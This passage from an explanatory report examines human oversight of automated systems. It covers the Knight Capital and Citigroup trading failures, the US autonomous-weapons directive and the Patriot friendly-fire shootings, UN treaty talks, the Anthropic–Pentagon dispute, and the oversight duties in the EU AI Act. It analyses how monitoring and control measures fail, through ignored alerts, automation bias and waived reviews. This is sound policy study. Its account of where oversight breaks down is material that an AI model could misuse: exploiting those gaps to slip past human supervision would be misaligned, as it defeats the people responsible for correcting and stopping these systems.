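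The rate surely varied, but the averages show that even a very alert supervisor could only have limited the damage. Even if an alert met the EU's five-second deadline, a program like Knight's could have made thousands of trades before it appeared, so the automatic controls have to work first.

Knight's automatic controls didn't stop the orders. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which the positions would have exceeded in less than a second at the average rate. But Knight hadn't linked this limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool when the market opened. They had to notice problems themselves because the tool gave no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from because the account also held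 positions from other sources.

Knight's technology staff made the fault worse when they tried to fix it. While the router was still connected to the market, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though that decision would have been much simpler than diagnosing the fault.

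Several controls could have prevented or contained the loss. The SEC points out that a second technician could have spotted the missed server. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would also have exposed the fault, since the 212 customer orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each. But a firm-wide capital threshold that automatically blocked further orders, which the market access rule already required, would probably have been the most useful, because it would have worked even if nobody had foreseen or understood this particular error.

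Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, but had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was under 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a far stronger incentive to improve.

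The certification by Knight's chief executive did little to help. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required certifying that the controls did comply. The SEC found the wording to be an unintentional drafting error. Correct wording wouldn't have fixed the router, and the chief executive relied on reports from staff who hadn't considered in their reviews whether the router might malfunction.

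### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader mistakenly entered the value in the field for the number of units. This created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

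The trader then had two chances to stop. At 8:56 a pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, explains that 65 of these were "hard blocks", which a trader can't override. The others were "soft blocks", which the trader could dismiss without reading them all, and did. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

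The hard blocks had removed $248 billion of the basket, and the trading system blocked a little more, leaving $189 billion of orders for an algorithm to execute gradually over the day. Over the next few minutes, other automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the basket starting to trade.

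The monitoring teams played no part in stopping the orders. The team that normally watched internal orders had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of scheduled leave, and that desk failed to react to 284 alerts. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

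A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk didn't have one. London did have a $2 billion hard limit on each stock in a basket, which Citigroup later reduced to $250 million. The PRA also criticized the firm for testing each system separately, which could miss gaps that appear when an order moves between systems.

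In this case a person approved the error twice before the order went out, and the controls that worked best were those that nobody could click through. But the trader also found the mistake, which several layers of automation had only partly contained. The trader caught it in time because the algorithm was trading slowly. In 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. A program running at full speed would have left far less to cancel. Slowing a program down can therefore make human oversight possible where warnings alone would fail.

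The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts of 30% for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) reports that Germany also fined Citigroup's German unit €12.975 million.

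### Who is accountable

In both cases regulators fined the firm. Citigroup's German unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, but BaFin, the German regulator, held that the unit remained responsible, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). An EU investment firm that buys an algorithm is also "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules, according to ESMA.

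A trading firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must satisfy itself that the algorithm is safe, whereas in aviation an autopilot's manufacturer must prove to the regulator that its design is safe. The trading firm may not know enough to judge. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money, found that those using third-party algorithms relied on the vendor for simulation tests, and that some didn't have a good understanding of how the algorithms had been developed.

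US rules also cover some of the people who write trading programs. FINRA has issued Notice 15-09 on supervising algorithmic trading and Notice 16-21 on registration. Under the registration rule, people at member firms must register as securities traders and pass an exam if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares, or if they supervise that work from day to day. A junior programmer who only carries out someone else's design generally doesn't have to register. The requirement gives FINRA a named person it can question and discipline, and ensures that this person knows at least the basic trading rules.

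The UK concentrates on senior managers, whom regulators must approve and can act against personally if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The PRA expects firms to identify which senior managers are responsible for algorithmic trading. Some firms in the FCA's review required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, even minor ones. Others hadn't clearly documented who was responsible for their trading limits. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It also required formal attestations from two, as it later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

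US futures rules put more of the burden on exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed registering certain algorithmic traders but withdrew the plan in 2020. It adopted principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

### Models that learn

The binding rules don't distinguish between a model that has learned from data and code written by a programmer. The market access rule applies to orders, however a firm generates them. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, according to the law firm Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Trading isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either, although the list is reviewed every year.

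US regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. CFTC staff advised firms in December 2024 that their current obligations still apply when they use AI, and FINRA has taken the same position. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA also warned of AI agents that act without a person validating or approving their actions. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology in their dealings with investors. The proposal did not address the safety of trading systems.

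It makes sense for automatic limits to treat all programs alike. A $10 million threshold blocks a larger order whether it came from a neural network or a typing error, and nobody has to explain the model first. A firm that tests fixed code can be fairly confident that the same code will run the next day, but a model that keeps learning is harder to test because its behavior may change afterward.

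ESMA's briefing partly addresses this. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This concern is right, but the briefing doesn't specify how many small changes or how much drift would trigger a test, so firms have to decide for themselves.

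According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, firms setting limits should consider whether a model's trading signals are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. They should also consider the particular risks of techniques such as reinforcement learning and generative AI. Compliance staff, who already need a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, should understand how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The FCA's review suggests that this will be difficult for some firms, because it found compliance staff with only a weak understanding of the existing controls.

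## How much human judgment must come before a weapon uses force?

US military policy lets commanders control some weapons much as a trading firm controls its programs, mostly by setting limits in advance. The main policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike.

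The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in 2012. The 2023 text was the first major update, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated edition by the official who had led the original drafting group. The directive is departmental policy, not a statute. It doesn't cover mines or cyber operations, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't bind the CIA.

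### What "appropriate" means

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government said that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the different functions of a single weapon. It also distinguished judgment over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a system.

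Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy enemy radars in a stretch of empty desert for one hour. The commander doesn't know which radar the drone will hit, but has decided what it may attack and has good reason to expect no civilians nearby. Sending the same drone over a city for a week would be much harder to justify. The directive sets no specific area or number of hours beyond which human judgment becomes inadequate.

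It does require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to activate or deactivate its functions. The armed services must test the weapon against enemies who adapt, and certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

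Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving the central phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a rule that suits a ship's missile defences would be far too loose for a drone hunting people. But the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell from past decisions what "appropriate" has meant in practice.

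### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by whether a person selects the target.

| Category | What the operator does | Kind of control | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group of targets | A gate | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack | A switch | Required, except for certain defences |
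| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Limits set in advance | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. Tanks of a given model don't count as a specific group, so a weapon that searches for and attacks any tank of that model is autonomous.

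These categories depend on who selects the target, not on how easily a person can stop the weapon. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous if an operator selected its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. An autonomous weapon with a working abort button may give its operator more power to prevent a mistake.

A weapon also remains semi-autonomous when software finds targets, ranks them and recommends when to fire, provided that an operator selects the targets. The operator is then in the loop, but may know little about a target beyond what the software displays. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The recommendation software would then get the same scrutiny as the missile. This is sensible because automation bias can undermine the operator's decision well before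 the weapon launches.

### The senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields the weapon, a second approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

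A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. Neither this rule nor ESMA's guidance on retrained trading models defines how much change is too much.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). After a waiver, the services must still design the weapon for human judgment, test it and review its legality, but the senior reviewers don't check that they have done so before the weapon is fielded. A legislative provision summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

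The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version drops this rule. The effect may be limited, because a weapon designed to select its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so generally needs senior review. But a weapon that passes review may now have such a mode, and the risk of enemy jamming gives the military a reason to want one.

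### Defences with seconds to respond

The exemptions from senior review include defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defenders can handle one by one.

For example, suppose a ship's radar detects 20 missiles at a distance of 24 kilometres, all flying at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 80 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge each one can approve shots at only eight. Requiring approval for every shot would leave the ship undefended against the other 12.

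The exemption lets a defensive system select and attack targets by itself while an operator supervises. It covers the local defence of staffed bases and of ships, vehicles or aircraft with people on board. The targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment such as missiles and drones, so the exemption doesn't cover a gun that selects people as targets. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend deployed unmanned vehicles.

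Supervision here means the operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the operator to do so. An operator who can't judge each shot may still notice that the system is firing at the wrong targets and switch it off, but only after it has fired some shots.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery uses radar to detect and classify incoming aircraft and missiles. It can engage targets automatically or wait for an operator's approval to fire.

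On 22 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired.

The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found several causes. The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on many missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so it had a poorer picture of nearby air traffic. The crew's training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false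 alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide, compared with the four seconds that the FAA's autopilot tests allow a pilot in cruise, but they had little information with which to challenge the classification. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was approaching, so waiting seemed to risk their own lives.

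On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to the 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew had orders to ready the launchers, not to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the operating procedures were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in this war enemy missiles were rare and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights in view of dozens of batteries, even a very low error rate could cause deaths.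 The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

The Tornado's loss suggests that requiring human approval would not be enough alone, because a person did decide to fire. The crew that fired also needed a working link to other units, a reliable way to identify friendly aircraft and practice at doubting the machine. The F/A-18 case better supports requiring approval, since the officer who gave the order didn't intend to fire yet.

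A system like Patriot, guarding a base against missiles under an operator's supervision, would probably be exempt from senior review today. That is uncomfortable, given how well investigators have documented its failures. Three officials in Washington could hardly have known that one aircraft's identification equipment would fail, but they might have noticed that the classification criteria were too broad and that the training didn't cover false alarms.

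### Changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but there had been no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to a hurried rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

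The Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate an attack, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. These requirements are more specific than "appropriate levels". But the committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

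The Pentagon is also preparing to use far more unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. If each operator supervises more weapons, each weapon will get less of that operator's attention. The 2023 directive does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise.

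### Meaningful human control and other standards

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. Some take it to mean that a person must approve each attack. Others would accept a weapon that selects its own targets if its user understands how it works and tightly limits where, when and against what it operates.

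The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise account in 2018. Their account requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and at least one person to understand the system and recognize their moral responsibility for what it does. A drone that keeps attacking soldiers after they surrender, because its designers gave it no way to recognize surrender, would fail the first condition even if a commander had pressed a button to launch it.

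The US government has resisted the word "control", arguing that more manual control can make an attack less accurate. A guided missile may hit its target more reliably than a gun that someone aims by hand. This is a fair objection to requiring continuous manual control, but a weaker one to the looser versions of the standard, which mostly limit targets, time and place.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene in time. A missile defence system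 could meet these conditions, but an autonomous gun for shooting enemy soldiers would be banned. Directive 3000.09 allows such a gun if it passes senior review.

The United Kingdom uses both kinds of language. Its 2024 military guidance refers to "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Context-appropriate" leaves almost as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate". The UK also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. The EU AI Act doesn't set a standard for EU members' weapons, because it excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

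China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it described these as lethal weapons that act without human control throughout their mission, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would cover very little, because a weapon would have to meet all of these conditions, and one with an off switch would not.

Russia says existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. The United States also relies on existing law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. This position has some merit, since those duties apply to any weapon. But the law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search for targets before a person must reconsider the attack, and supporters of a treaty want that kind of limit.

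### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument" by the end of 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's draft of May 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the preferred words of both camps. That September, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Many supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and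 limit the others.

At the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, support has been much broader. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first but opposed the one in 2025. Voting for further talks doesn't necessarily mean supporting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument by the middle of the convention's review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

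Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference in Geneva. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status. It could still become a binding protocol, but only by a further consensus decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

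Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could set a clear standard without waiting for Russia or the United States. But neither country would have to follow it, and both have strong reasons to develop these weapons.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have committed more firmly to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. The United Kingdom and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equivalent public commitment.

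These are political commitments, not treaty obligations. The Senate committee's 2026 bill would go further by prohibiting, in US law, using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

The American commitment rightly covers information as well as the launch itself. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, with no independent way to check it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Petrov had time to think and a reason to doubt the system. People would be less likely to have either if AI systems combined many sources into one confident assessment.

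A broader understanding between the United States and China may exist, but its terms are unclear. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement would conflict with Directive 3000.09 if "involved" means that a person must approve each attack, but it would change very little if a person only has to activate the weapon.

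### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government does. The Pentagon wanted to use commercial models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to their possible use for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons that attack without human intervention. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

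Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which in effect barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The company sued. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in its favour over the summer, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the Pentagon had used security as a pretext for retaliation (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

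A promise to obey the law didn't resolve the dispute, partly because the US directive permits some weapons to attack without further human intervention. "All lawful uses" could therefore include what Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a private company deciding which military operations may go ahead. But Anthropic also had a reasonable interest in keeping its model from being used for a task it thought the model couldn't do safely.

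The June memorandum favors the government by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on or prevent its use. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault could still warn the military, but someone in the government would have to decide whether to stop using the system.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

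Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorize, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The machine has no legal duties. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a crowded town is responsible for that decision, even if software selects each target.

"Command responsibility" is a narrower doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It fits autonomous weapons poorly, because a machine can't commit a crime or be punished. The doctrine still applies if human subordinates misuse the weapon. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own conduct in ordering the attack.

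A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war and may owe compensation, even if no individual is convicted. Victims may still find it hard to bring a claim.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be blamed for a war crime. The designers couldn't foresee every choice the machine would make, the commander didn't control those choices, and punishing a machine would be meaningless. He considered it wrong to use such weapons because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes.

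One reply is that commanders accept this kind of uncertainty whenever they use a weapon. An officer who orders artillery fire can't predict where every shell will land, but is responsible for deciding that the risk is acceptable. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it would weaken as machines made more of their own choices. The reply remains convincing for a weapon that attacks radars in an area the commander has checked, but much less so for one that interprets a vague order and chooses how to carry it out.

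Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a different reply in 2016, arguing that governments can decide how often a weapon may fail, as engineers and public officials do for bridges. A rare bridge collapse needn't be anyone's fault if the engineers and officials set a responsible standard and met it. But the people who use a bridge generally benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone have no say in what error rate a foreign army considers tolerable.

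Some of this gap exists without autonomy. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough, so a crew that fires on the wrong aircraft after an honest mistake generally commits no crime. Autonomy can make it harder to tell an honest mistake from a reckless decision, because investigators need to know why the machine selected a target and what its commander knew about its faults. The Senate committee's bill would require records of target-selection data and logic, and a central repository of failures and near misses. A commander who deployed a weapon despite several recorded failures of the same kind would find it much harder to claim that the next failure was unforeseeable.

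## What does the EU AI Act require of the people overseeing high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a single oversight standard for all the systems it classes as high-risk, whether they rank job applicants or help steer a surgical robot. The rules for autopilots, trading programs and weapons each cover one kind of machine. Under the Act, companies and public bodies must make it possible for people to understand, correct and stop high-risk systems, but generally nobody has to approve each output.

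### What the provider must build

The central provision is Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its current wording. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

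The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants might add a button that restores a rejected candidate and instruct employers to check a sample of rejections every week. Together, the measures must enable the overseer to do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a program that ranks applicants |
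|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions | Knowing that it copes badly with career breaks, and noticing if it suddenly rejects everyone from one university |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Reading a low-ranked application with an open mind |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means "better than 80% of applicants" or something else |
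| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing somebody the program ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspending the ranking without losing any applications |

The "safe state" matters for machines that are dangerous to stop. For example, a surgical robot that loses power in the middle of a cut could injure the patient.

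### Correction without approval

Article 14 requires what Baum and Laux call a switch. The last two abilities in the table let a person intervene, and the other three help that person judge when to do so. None of them requires the system to wait for a person before acting. Under Article 14 alone, a bank could let software refuse loans automatically while trained staff monitored it and could reverse its decisions, although EU data protection law may forbid this.

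The Act does require human approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. So the legislators knew how to require approval when they wanted it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm, since it might lead to an arrest.

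The AI Act sets no minimum time for an overseer to respond, unlike the FAA's guidance on autopilots, and no maximum number of cases per person. The power in Article 14 to override the system "in any particular situation" presumably implies enough time to use it, at least when nobody can undo the result. A provider whose system acts too fast for a person to intervene would have to rely mostly on limits set in advance, and Article 14 doesn't specify how far those can replace human intervention.

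### What the deployer must do

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a powerless advisory group like Ofqual's would not be enough. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, but can otherwise organise the work as they like.

Some organisations may underestimate this duty. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who an overseer's manager is, but not whether the overseer has had any training or could halt the system when busy.

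The 2026 amendment to the Act makes this distinction more important. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support its development, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

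Deployers must also monitor the system as a whole. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

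Employers have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also inform people when a system for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act makes or helps make decisions about them. This partly solves the problem that people may never ask for a review because they don't know a machine was involved.

All these duties bind the provider or the deployer, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. The caps are lower for smaller companies. An employee who misses an error doesn't personally breach Article 14 or 26, but may still be responsible under other laws or an employment contract. This seems fair, because the employee usually doesn't choose the software or the workload.

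### The right to an explanation

The affected person may be the first to notice a mistake. A loan applicant knows whether a recorded debt is theirs, while the bank's overseer may have no reason to question it. Under *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's website, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

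The right applies if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the listed uses, excluding critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A patient therefore can't invoke it against software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right doesn't apply where other EU laws already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

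Article 86 entitles people to an explanation, but not to a new decision or a human review. BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer organisations, sensibly argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant told only that "an automated system considered several factors" would learn almost nothing, but one told that an unpaid debt of €900 lowered their score would know what to dispute.

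### Which sectors the Act covers

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. The first is that the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. These rules affect the seven sectors very differently.

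| Sector | Treatment under the AI Act | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Mostly left to aviation law, which must take the high-risk requirements into account | Not directly |
| Medicine | High-risk through product law, for many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Sentencing | Listed use, for tools that assist judges and for police tools that assess reoffending | 2 December 2027 |
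| Weapons | Excluded if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Never |
| Trading | Not on the list | Not at present |
| Hiring | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit | Listed use, for assessing individuals | 2 December 2027 |

A bank could therefore have to meet Article 14 for software that scores a €5,000 loan application, but not for an algorithm that trades billions of euros in shares. Trading already has detailed rules of its own, and the list of high-risk uses concentrates on risks to individuals. Only the Commission can add a use to the list without new legislation, and only under conditions set by the Act.

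The rules for medical devices may still change. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected. It can't use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers.

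The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### The exception for minor tasks

Some software for a listed use has little effect on the decision, so Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk category if it performs one of four limited kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret all four narrowly.

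| Exempt task | Would probably qualify | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting university applications by the level of study | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work that a person has completed | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in officials' earlier decisions on benefits | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
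| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

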